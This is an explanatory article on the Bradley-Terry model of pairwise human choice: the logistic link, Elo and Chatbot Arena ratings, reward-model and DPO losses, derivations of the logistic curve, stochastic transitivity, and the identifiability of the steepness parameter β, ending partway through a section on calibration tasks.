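# The Bradley-Terry model of human pairwise choice: the logistic curve, its steepness, and indifference

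## What is the Bradley-Terry model, and what does it predict?

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula for the probability that one option wins a comparison with another. It assigns each option a single hidden number, and the difference between two options' numbers determines the probability. Statisticians have applied it to chess players, wines, academic journals and universities. Its two main uses in artificial intelligence are turning people's comparisons into a training signal for language models and ranking those models by votes on public leaderboards. Both uses rely on the formula as a working assumption about how people choose.

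### From a vote to a probability

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website where a visitor types any question, reads the answers of two anonymous language models side by side, and votes for the better one. They collect comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to hold many people to one grading standard. In a pairwise choice like this, a person sees two options and says which is better, or that they are equal.

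Call the two answers A and B, and suppose that 75 out of 100 visitors who see this pair vote for A. The model explains the split by giving each answer a *value*, written $u$, which nobody observes directly. Economists call the same quantity utility and machine-learning researchers call it reward. The *value gap* is $d = u_A - u_B$, and the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d)}.$$

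The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The *odds* of A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, here 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The formula implies that the odds equal $\exp(d)$, so the logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, is $d$. The gap between these two answers is therefore $\log 3$, about 1.10.

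Equal increases in the gap $d$ add equal amounts to the log-odds but not to the probability. Moving $d$ from 0 to 1 raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 73%, while moving it from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. The formula also doesn't show whether the 25 dissenting votes come from people with different tastes or from people with the same taste who misread an answer.

### The same formula in three forms

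The oldest form uses ratios. Give each option a positive *strength* $\gamma$, and let its chance of winning be its share of the two strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

Setting $u = \log \gamma$ and dividing top and bottom by $\gamma_A$ gives back the logistic form. In their survey of the statistics, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prefer the logistic form because values can be any real number, whereas strengths have to stay positive.

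Chess players know a third form, the Elo rating. It stretches the values by a factor of $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and shifts them so that typical ratings are comfortable positive numbers. With ratings $R$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 100 points multiplies them by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.78. Odds of 1.78 to 1 are a probability of 1.78/2.78, or 64%.

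| Value gap $d$ | Odds for A | Chance that A wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 100 |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 120 |
| 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 1.79 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 311 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |

Official chess ratings follow this curve closely but not exactly. The conversion table in the rating regulations of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives .64 for a lead of 99 to 106 points, but it gives .92 for 392 to 411 points, while the formula gives .909 at 400. FIDE's older *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula only as a close approximation to the tables. The chess figure is an expected score, with a draw worth half a point, so it equals the chance of winning only when there are no draws.

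Ranks on a leaderboard can exaggerate the differences between models, so it is worth converting the rating gaps into win rates by hand. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the voting site, listed nine models after 4,700 votes. The first led the last by 311 points, which predicts an 86% win rate, and led the second by 87, which predicts 62%. The gaps between frontier models can be much smaller. In the sample leaderboard that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software for the site, the first and tenth models are 63 points apart. On the 400-point scale, that gap predicts a 59% chance that a voter prefers the first model to the tenth.

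### Three options

So far the model has only restated one percentage as one gap. It starts to predict something when a third option comes in. Suppose people choose A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1. Gaps add, so

$$u_A - u_C = (u_A - u_B) + (u_B - u_C) = \log 3 + \log 2 = \log 6.$$

If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C give all three odds.

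Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this multiplication rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and give an equivalent rule about cycles. If the votes on the three pairs are independent, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" and its reverse must be equally likely. In the example, each has a probability of 1 in 14. The model allows cycles to occur by chance, but it rules out a population that favors one direction over the other.

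### What the model commits its user to

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one number and uses it in every comparison, so an answer cannot be strong against terse rivals and weak against chatty ones. Fang and colleagues note that $n$ options form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the model has only $n-1$ free numbers to describe them all. For the 50 or so language models on Chatbot Arena in January 2024, that means 49 numbers for 1,225 pairs. Having so few numbers makes it possible to rank language models that have rarely or never been compared with each other. However, Bradley-Terry cannot represent rock-paper-scissors patterns, where each option reliably beats the next one round the circle.

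The Bradley-Terry model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts the same split of votes whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that answers are independent of one another once the values are given, so a voter's last choice has no bearing on the next and the order of the votes carries no information. It also assumes that the values don't change. A model that changes while keeping the same name breaks this assumption, so when Arena, as the voting site is now called, moved to Bradley-Terry ratings in late 2023, it began to list dated versions of commercial models separately. Two versions of GPT-4 were rated 49 points apart.

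Few users of the model believe these assumptions are literally true. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the formula as a local approximation that yields a workable likelihood, and explicitly avoids claiming that human values are single numbers or follow a logistic curve.

### Estimating the values from votes

In practice the values are unknown and the votes are known, so statisticians run the formula backwards. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*: choose the values under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Since the votes are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over all comparisons:

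$$\ell(u) = \sum_{\text{votes}} \log \sigma(u_{\text{winner}} - u_{\text{loser}}).$$

When the slope of this sum is zero, the fitted model predicts the same number of wins for each option as in the data, which is easy to check.

Suppose each of three pairs gets 100 votes. A beats B 75 times and B beats C 67 times, close to the earlier example, but A beats C only 80 times instead of 86. No set of values reproduces all three results. The best fit, with $u_C$ set to 0, is $u_A = 1.56$ and $u_B = 0.59$, which gives win rates of 72%, 64% and 83%. Every pair is off by about three points, but each item's total wins match. A, for example, has 155 in both the data and the fit. Detecting the mismatch requires comparing predicted and observed rates for each pair, because it isn't visible in the fitted values alone. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with side-by-side charts in their launch post,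 and judged that the ratings predicted win rates "relatively well".

Adding the same constant to all values leaves every gap, and so every probability, unchanged. The analyst therefore can't estimate the overall level from the data and has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set one model's value to zero; others make the values sum to zero. A rating of 1169 is meaningful only in comparison with the other ratings.

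If A has won every comparison, $u_A$ also has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as $u_A$ grows. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition for finite estimates, which goes back to Ford in 1957: however one divides the options into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first. A Bayesian analyst avoids the problem by starting from a prior guess about the values.

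Elo's procedure fits the same curve one game at a time. After each game, a player's rating moves by a constant $K$ times the difference between actual and expected score. With $K = 20$, a player with an expected score of 0.64 gains 7.2 points for a win. Updating after every game suits chess because players' skill changes. Arena switched to fitting all votes at once because language models with fixed weights do not change and it found the running ratings unstable. Arena's *FAQ* still lists Bradley-Terry as the method behind its rankings.

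### From the likelihood to a reward model

A leaderboard has a fixed list of options, and each gets its own number. A developer who wants to train a language model needs values for answers that nobody has compared yet. The solution is to let a neural network compute the value from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Such a network is a *reward model*, and its training loss is the likelihood above with the sign reversed. Writing $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected,

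$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(u(x, y_w) - u(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

If the network gives both responses the same value, the loss on the comparison is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the network values the response the person chose 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it values that response 2 lower.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, and the value of a clip was the sum of its predicted rewards. The team modified the formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people still make errors even when one clip is far better. This share, the *lapse rate*, keeps every predicted probability at or below 95%.

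Because people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change any predicted choice, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. So we can't conclude from the comparisons alone that a response with reward 2 on one prompt is better than a response with reward 1 on another.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model, called the *policy* $\pi$, to produce responses with high reward while staying close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

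$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[u(x,y)\right] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the KL coefficient $\kappa$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The argument is short. The policy that solves the problem above is

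$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{u(x,y)/\kappa}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$u(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, leaves the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

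$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, with $\kappa = 0.1$. The implied value gap is $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the implied chance that a person prefers the first response is 53%. DPO is thus a Bradley-Terry fit in which the values come from the policy, and it makes every assumption listed above. Rafailov and colleagues write β for κ, as does *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). This notation can cause confusion because the coefficient describes the training objective, not the people who made the comparisons.

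### A short history

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement in 1927 that used a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the ratio form to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had played each other more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, fitted it by what is now called maximum likelihood, and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. Almost nobody built on his work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the same model independently in 1952. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Elo's version entered American chess in the early 1960s.

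Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, date learning behaviour from preferences to two independent papers of 2011, before the language models that made it famous. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, and their loss was later used to train chatbots.

### Two missing pieces

The basic form has no parameter for how sharply people respond to a gap. In a more general version, the probability is $\sigma(\beta d)$, where the *steepness* β multiplies the gap; the formulas above fix β at 1. Someone with a high β nearly always picks the better option even when the gap is small, while someone with a β near zero picks each option about half the time.

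The model also has no outcome for "equal", because the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B sum to one. Yet Chatbot Arena has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and Christiano and colleagues let their contractors call two clips equally good. To make the data fit the model, Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, and Christiano and colleagues recorded an "equal" as half a vote for each clip. Zermelo had hinted at a similar method for drawn games. Under that rule, a hundred people who all find two answers equally good produce the same record as a hundred people with strong opinions who split fifty-fifty.

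## Why a logistic curve and not another one?

The Bradley-Terry model needs a *link function*, a curve that turns a value gap into a choice probability. The curve has to rise with the gap, stay between 0 and 1, and treat the two options alike, so that it passes through one half when the gap is zero. Many curves meet these requirements, including the normal curve, which Thurstone used. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty arguments that lead to the logistic curve, and the five below cover the main ideas. Some concern only the pattern in the percentages, while others describe how a person might reach a decision. The steepness β has quite different meanings in different arguments.

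### Odds that multiply

Good's 1955 argument starts from the rule in the three-option example, where odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 combined into 6 to 1. Write $L(A,B)$ for the log-odds of choosing A over B. If odds multiply along every chain, log-odds add:

$$L(A,C) = L(A,B) + L(B,C).$$

Now pick any option R as a reference point and define the value of A as $u_A = L(A,R)$. Since $L(R,B) = -L(B,R)$,

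$$L(A,B) = L(A,R) + L(R,B) = u_A - u_B.$$

The log-odds equal the value gap, so the probability is $\sigma(d)$. Anyone who accepts the multiplication rule has no choice of curve left.

In 1983, Jech offered a reason to accept the rule. Suppose A and C never meet, so we compare each with B. We count A as better if A beats B and B beats C, and C as better if both results go the other way. We ignore any other combination. The probability that A counts as better, divided by the probability that C does, is then the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Jech thought this was the one correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold". Thurstone's curve has its own chain rule, which adds distances on the normal scale instead of log-odds. For the same two results, it predicts that A beats C 87% of the time, against 86% for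 the logistic curve, a difference that few datasets could detect.

Bühlmann and Huber also derived the logistic curve in 1963, but from the assumption that the options' win totals contain all the information the votes give about their values. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three votes leaves every total unchanged, so the two sets of votes must be equally probable whatever the values are. This is the rule about cycles from the previous section, which is equivalent to Good's.

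Neither argument involves a mental process. Both define the values as log-odds, so β is 1 and steepness is not a separate parameter.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom is about choices from larger sets. Let $p_T(A)$ be the share of people who choose A from the full set $T$, and $p_S(A)$ the share who choose it from a smaller set $S$. The axiom is

$$p_S(A) = \frac{p_T(A)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

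Under the axiom, removing some options leaves the remaining shares in the same proportions. If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, people choose them from the full set 67%, 22% and 11% of the time. Without C, the ratio of A to B is still 3 to 1, so A gets 75%. If we take each option's share of the full set as its strength γ, the probability of choosing A over B is $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

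Luce defended the axiom by supposing that people narrow the options to a shortlist and then choose from it. For a simple decision, he argued, the chance of ending up with A shouldn't depend on which shortlist they made. He accepted that for complex choices it probably would.

The standard objection, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, concerns near copies. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and we add B′, a light rewording of B. The axiom keeps A and B equally likely, so if B′ is as attractive as B, A's share falls from a half to a third. But we would expect A to keep about half, with B and B′ sharing the rest. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) states that the logistic rule violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)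 states that the rule satisfies it. The rule does satisfy it, since adding B′ doesn't change the ratio of A's probability to B's, but people's choices may not.

The axiom doesn't fix the steepness either, because raising every strength to the power β gives new strengths that also satisfy it. Apart from the shortlist story, the axiom too is a claim about the form of the data.

### Noise in the values

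Thurstone's model does describe something going on inside the chooser. A person forms a momentary impression of each option, equal to its value plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher impression. So A wins when

$$u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < d.$$

The link function is then the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. Economists call models of this kind *random utility* models. If the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation $s$, their difference is normal with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and the choice probability is $\Phi(d/(s\sqrt{2}))$, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

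To get the logistic curve, the errors need to follow the *Gumbel* distribution, a lopsided bell with its longer tail on the high side. Write $\gamma_A = e^{\beta u_A}$, and likewise for B. The chance that the impression of A is at most $x$ is then

$$F_A(x) = \exp\left(-\gamma_A e^{-\beta x}\right).$$

To find the probability that A wins, take each possible impression $x$ of A, multiply its density by the chance that B comes in lower, and add up:

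$$P(A \succ B) = \int F_B(x)\,F_A'(x)\,dx = \int \beta\gamma_A e^{-\beta x}\exp\left(-(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)e^{-\beta x}\right)dx = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B} = \sigma(\beta d).$$

Here the steepness is a measure of noise. The standard deviation of each error is $\pi/(\beta\sqrt{6})$, so halving the noise doubles β.

Thompson and Singh gave a reason in 1967 for using the Gumbel distribution, beyond the fact that it makes the integral work. They supposed that an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it will be roughly normal, and Thurstone's curve follows. If it is their maximum, the limit is a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimuli, and the logistic curve follows. On this account, which curve fits depends on whether a reader weighs all of an answer's features (normal) or judges it by the most striking one (logistic).

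The choice can also be modeled as a race. Reasons for A and reasons for B come to mind at random, each kind at its own constant rate, and the person chooses the first option to collect $r$ reasons. Stern showed in 1990 that this gives the Bradley-Terry model when $r$ is 1, with the rates as strengths, and that increasing $r$ gives a continuum of models that approaches Thurstone's.

The errors in a random utility model could equally represent differences in taste between people instead of variation within one person's mind. In that case the Gumbel distribution may not fit, because it has a single peak and the distribution for a divisive answer might have two. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as the special case with a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape, and trains reward models that learn a whole distribution of scores for each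 response. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models. However, the new models also take their scores from the language model's vocabulary instead of a separate output layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise's shape.

The derivation also assumes that the errors are independent and equally large for every option. But two answers can share an error. For example, a reader who is in no mood for long answers will rate two long answers lower. The shared error cancels when the reader compares them, so people will choose between them more consistently than the model predicts.

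### As random as possible

Another argument for the logistic curve uses the principle of *maximum entropy*, which is to pick the most random distribution that fits what we know. In this case, we know that people choose better than chance but not perfectly, and we don't know how they go wrong.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the logistic curve for a person who *satisfices*, Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. The most random way of choosing that meets this condition gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta u)$, which with two options is $\sigma(\beta d)$. The steepness β depends on how much reward the person is willing to lose. As ε goes to zero, β goes to infinity, and when ε equals the loss from picking at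 random, β is zero. If ε is larger than that, β is negative.

This works for one set of options at a time, but with only two options, the condition alone determines the choice probabilities. If a person picks the better option with probability $p$, the average shortfall is $(1-p)d$. Fixing the shortfall at $\varepsilon$ therefore gives $p = 1 - \varepsilon/d$, so maximizing entropy has no effect. That curve isn't logistic, and nobody behaves as it predicts. With a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, a person would pick the better option 75% of the time at a gap of 1, half the time at a gap of 0.5, and never at a gap of 0.25. To get one logistic curve for all pairs, the condition has to apply to the average value over many comparisons together, which gives a single $\beta$ for all of them.

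Another repair is to give decisiveness a price. Cundy and Filan describe an account by Ortega and Braun (2013) in which a person starts out indifferent and spends energy on finding out which option is better. For a pair, the person chooses $p$ to maximize

$$p\,d - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)\Big].$$

The bracket measures how far the person has moved from fifty-fifty, and $1/\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta d$, so if $1/\beta$ is the same for every pair, the curve is equally steep for every pair. The algebra is the same as for the RLHF objective in the previous section, with a person in place of the policy and $1/\beta$ in place of κ.

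Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988 used entropy without modeling a chooser. They looked for the most random, or maximum-entropy, set of win probabilities that gives every option its observed number of wins, and found the Bradley-Terry model. The options' values are the weights that the calculation puts on those conditions. This makes the logistic curve a cautious summary of the win totals rather than a theory of choice. Luce doubted that maximum entropy had any place in the study of choice.

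I think the weak point in all of these arguments is the phrase "as random as possible".

Systematic errors violate the assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring among the systematic ways people depart from their best option, and no value of β reproduces these patterns.

### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Psychology's *drift-diffusion model*, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes more literally how a decision unfolds. A person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$, with random jitter of size $s$. The person chooses A if the total reaches $+a$ first and B if it reaches $-a$ first. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that the values themselves stay fixed, and all the randomness comes from the evidence.

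A version with discrete steps shows why the result is logistic. Suppose each piece of evidence favors A with odds of $q$ to 1, and the person stops when one side leads by $r$ pieces. Any sequence that ends in a win for A has $r$ more pieces for A than for B. Swapping every piece for its opposite gives a sequence that ends in a win for B, and the original sequence is $q^r$ times as likely as the swapped one. Every winning sequence pairs off this way, so the overall odds of A are $q^r$. With odds of 1.2 to 1 for each piece and a required lead of 6, the overall odds are about 3 to 1.

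Making the steps smaller and more frequent turns this into the continuous model, with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2va}{s^2}\right).$$

If the drift is proportional to the value gap, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set the drift equal to $d$ and the jitter to 1, which makes the steepness $2a$. They interpret the boundary height $a$ as caution, which can depend on both the person and the task. A steep curve may therefore come from caution rather than perceptiveness.

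A more cautious chooser, with a higher boundary, takes longer to decide. In the same setup, the average decision time is $a\tanh(ad)/d$, or $a^2$ when the options are equal. With a gap of 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases the chance of picking the better option from 88% to 98% and makes the decision take about two and a half times as long. Decisions also take longer when the gap is smaller.

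This derivation is the easiest of the five to test as an account of a mental process, because it is the only one that predicts anything about time. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that, for a given drift and boundary, the predicted distribution of decision times is, rather surprisingly, the same whichever option wins. This is because each mirror image has the same length as its original.

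The logistic curve depends on the stopping rule. If a person stops after a fixed time $t$ instead of at a fixed amount of evidence, the total evidence is normally distributed and the chance of choosing A is $\Phi(v\sqrt{t}/s)$, which is Thurstone's curve. A rater who has a fixed number of seconds per comparison might therefore fit Thurstone's model better than Bradley and Terry's.

### How far apart are the two curves?

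For most purposes, the choice between the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve hardly matters. Statisticians usually match the two by multiplying the gap inside the logistic function by 1.702. If $x$ is the gap measured in standard deviations of Thurstone's noise difference, $\sigma(1.702x)$ and $\Phi(x)$ never differ by more than one percentage point. Hamilton and colleagues report that models fitted with the two curves are usually very similar.

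The ratio between the two error rates is another matter:

| Gap $x$ | Worse option wins, normal | Worse option wins, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 31 |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 190 |
| 4 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 900 |

Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by the same factor on the logistic curve, whereas on the normal curve the factor grows as the gap widens.

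This matters when one answer is plainly bad, for example a reply in the wrong language. Almost everyone rejects it, and the few votes it gets determine how low its value goes. If it gets 1 vote in 1,000, the gap is 3.09 on the normal curve and 4.06 on the logistic, about a third larger. It also matters when the model has to extrapolate. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. C would then beat A once in 362 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 2,000 under the normal curve.

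The two curves also differ in how much a stray click affects the fit. A vote against a gap of 4 pulls on the fitted gap about two and a half times as hard under the normal curve as under the logistic. The pull of one vote has an upper limit under the logistic but none under the normal, so the logistic fit is less sensitive to mistaken votes.

Careless votes could easily matter more than the choice of curve. With the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the bad answer gets 5% of the votes however bad it is. Without a lapse rate, a logistic fit would turn that 5% into a gap of 1.73, and a normal fit would turn it into 1.64. Both curves would make a terrible answer look mediocre, and adding a lapse rate would help more than changing the curve.

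### What every fixed link has in common

Since the curves are so hard to tell apart, it is useful to have a test that doesn't depend on the choice between them. *Stochastic transitivity* provides one. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Three versions of the condition put different lower limits on how often they choose A over C:

| Form | Requirement |
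|---|---|
| Weak | $P(A \succ C) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$ |
| Moderate | $P(A \succ C) \ge \min\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$ |
| Strong | $P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$ |

Any model with one increasing link $F$ for all pairs implies the strong form. Because $F(0)$ is one half, the two majorities mean that $u_A \ge u_B$ and $u_B \ge u_C$. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Because $F$ is increasing, the probability of choosing A over C is also at least as large as either of the other two.

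The proof doesn't depend on the logistic formula. It also applies to Thurstone's model with equal, independent noise and to a logistic curve with a constant lapse rate, which is still an increasing curve. A clear violation of the strong form therefore rules out the whole family, whatever the link or steepness.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment by Clithero. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%. The strong form requires the last figure to be at least 84%, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 88%. The moderate form requires it to be at least 58%, so the data satisfy that form.

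It would be too quick to conclude that the individual choosers were inconsistent. Si shows that four groups of people with fixed rankings produce exactly these percentages:

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

Nobody in this population ever makes an error. The violation comes from pooling people who like chocolate with people who don't, which creates a kind of shared noise that random utility with independent errors excludes. Mixtures can even break the weak form. For example, three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce a cycle in which each option beats the next by two to one. But Si shows that no mixture of people who each follow a fixed link can produce choices in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats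 C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. In that case, some pairs must be harder to compare than others.

One can build that difficulty into the model. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a proposal by He and Natenzon in which the gap is divided by a distance between the two options:

$$P(A \succ B) = F\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{m(A,B)}\right).$$

Here $m$ must behave like an ordinary distance, so going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. In effect, every pair gets its own steepness. Two chocolate snacks are close together, so even a small gap in value produces a lopsided vote. He and Natenzon proved that this model is equivalent to moderate transitivity, apart from a refinement for exact equalities.

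The extra freedom makes estimation harder. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong form, an analyst can estimate a full table of win probabilities from noisy comparisons without knowing the link, and the error shrinks as the number of options grows. Under the moderate or weak form alone, no method can estimate the table meaningfully.

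## What does the steepness measure, and when can it be estimated?

With the steepness written out, the Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta d).$$

The table gives the chance of picking the better option for three gaps and five values of the steepness β.

| Steepness β | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
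| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the gap has no effect and every choice is a coin flip. As β grows, the curve approaches a step function, where the better option is always chosen unless the two are equal.

The steepness β is measured per unit of value, because multiplying it by a gap in value must give a pure number. A person picks the better option three times in four when the gap is about 1.1/β, which is 0.55 when β = 2. If we measured values in cents instead of dollars, β would be a hundredth as large, but the choice probabilities would stay the same. On the Elo scale, β is ln(10)/400 by definition, or about 0.0058 per rating point.

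Machine-learning papers often call β the rationality coefficient, but it depends on more than how rational the person is. A low β can also come from a hard task, a hurried rater or, when an analyst pools many people's votes, disagreement between them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, expect the same person to have a higher β when comparing two robot trajectories than when steering the robot by hand. They note that earlier work usually left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked one value for every kind of feedback.

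### Comparisons fix only the product

The figure 73% appears three times in the table, at β = 0.5 with a gap of 2, at β = 1 with a gap of 1, and at β = 2 with a gap of 0.5. This is a general problem. Take any steepness β and any set of values $u$, pick a positive number $c$, and replace them with $\beta' = c\beta$ and $u' = u/c$. Then

$$\beta'(u'_A - u'_B) = c\beta \cdot \frac{u_A - u_B}{c} = \beta(u_A - u_B).$$

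Doubling the steepness β and halving every value leaves every choice probability unchanged. Both versions therefore give any set of votes the same likelihood, and collecting more votes can't distinguish them. A million votes on a pair would determine βd very precisely, where d is the difference between the two values, but would not determine β. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the logistic curve, so Thurstone's model has the same problem.

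Choice odds still determine the ratios between gaps, whatever the steepness β is. If people choose A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, the gap between A and B is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6, times the gap between B and C.

Economists who model choices between products or transport routes have dealt for decades with a steepness that the data can't identify. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that the steepness still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. For example, if we fit values to votes from distracted visitors and use those values to predict the choices of careful experts, the predictions will be too close to fifty-fifty, even if both groups value the options the same way.

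The problem is worse for reward models, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the factor $c$ can then differ for every prompt. If a reward model shows a gap of 3 between two answers to a factual question and a gap of 1 between two poems, people may care more about the facts, or they may find facts easier to judge.

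If β can vary from pair to pair, the analyst can't recover even the ratios. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats β as the attention a person pays to a particular comparison. It shows that any values in the right order can then fit the choice probabilities perfectly, with $\beta_{AB}$ set to the observed log-odds divided by the assumed gap in value. If people can also have a default, meaning a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value, the analyst can't recover the order either. A larger reward model or a Bayesian prior doesn't remove the ambiguity, although a prior can hide it by favoring some explanations over others.

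### What can pin β down

The most direct way to estimate β is a *calibration task*, in which the experimenter knows the values. Ghosal and colleagues give a person a reward function, for example one that assigns points to the colors of squares on a grid, and ask for choices that score well. The reward gap between two options is therefore known, and β is the only unknown. If the gap is 1 and the person picks the better path 88 times out of 100, β is log(88/12), or about 2.

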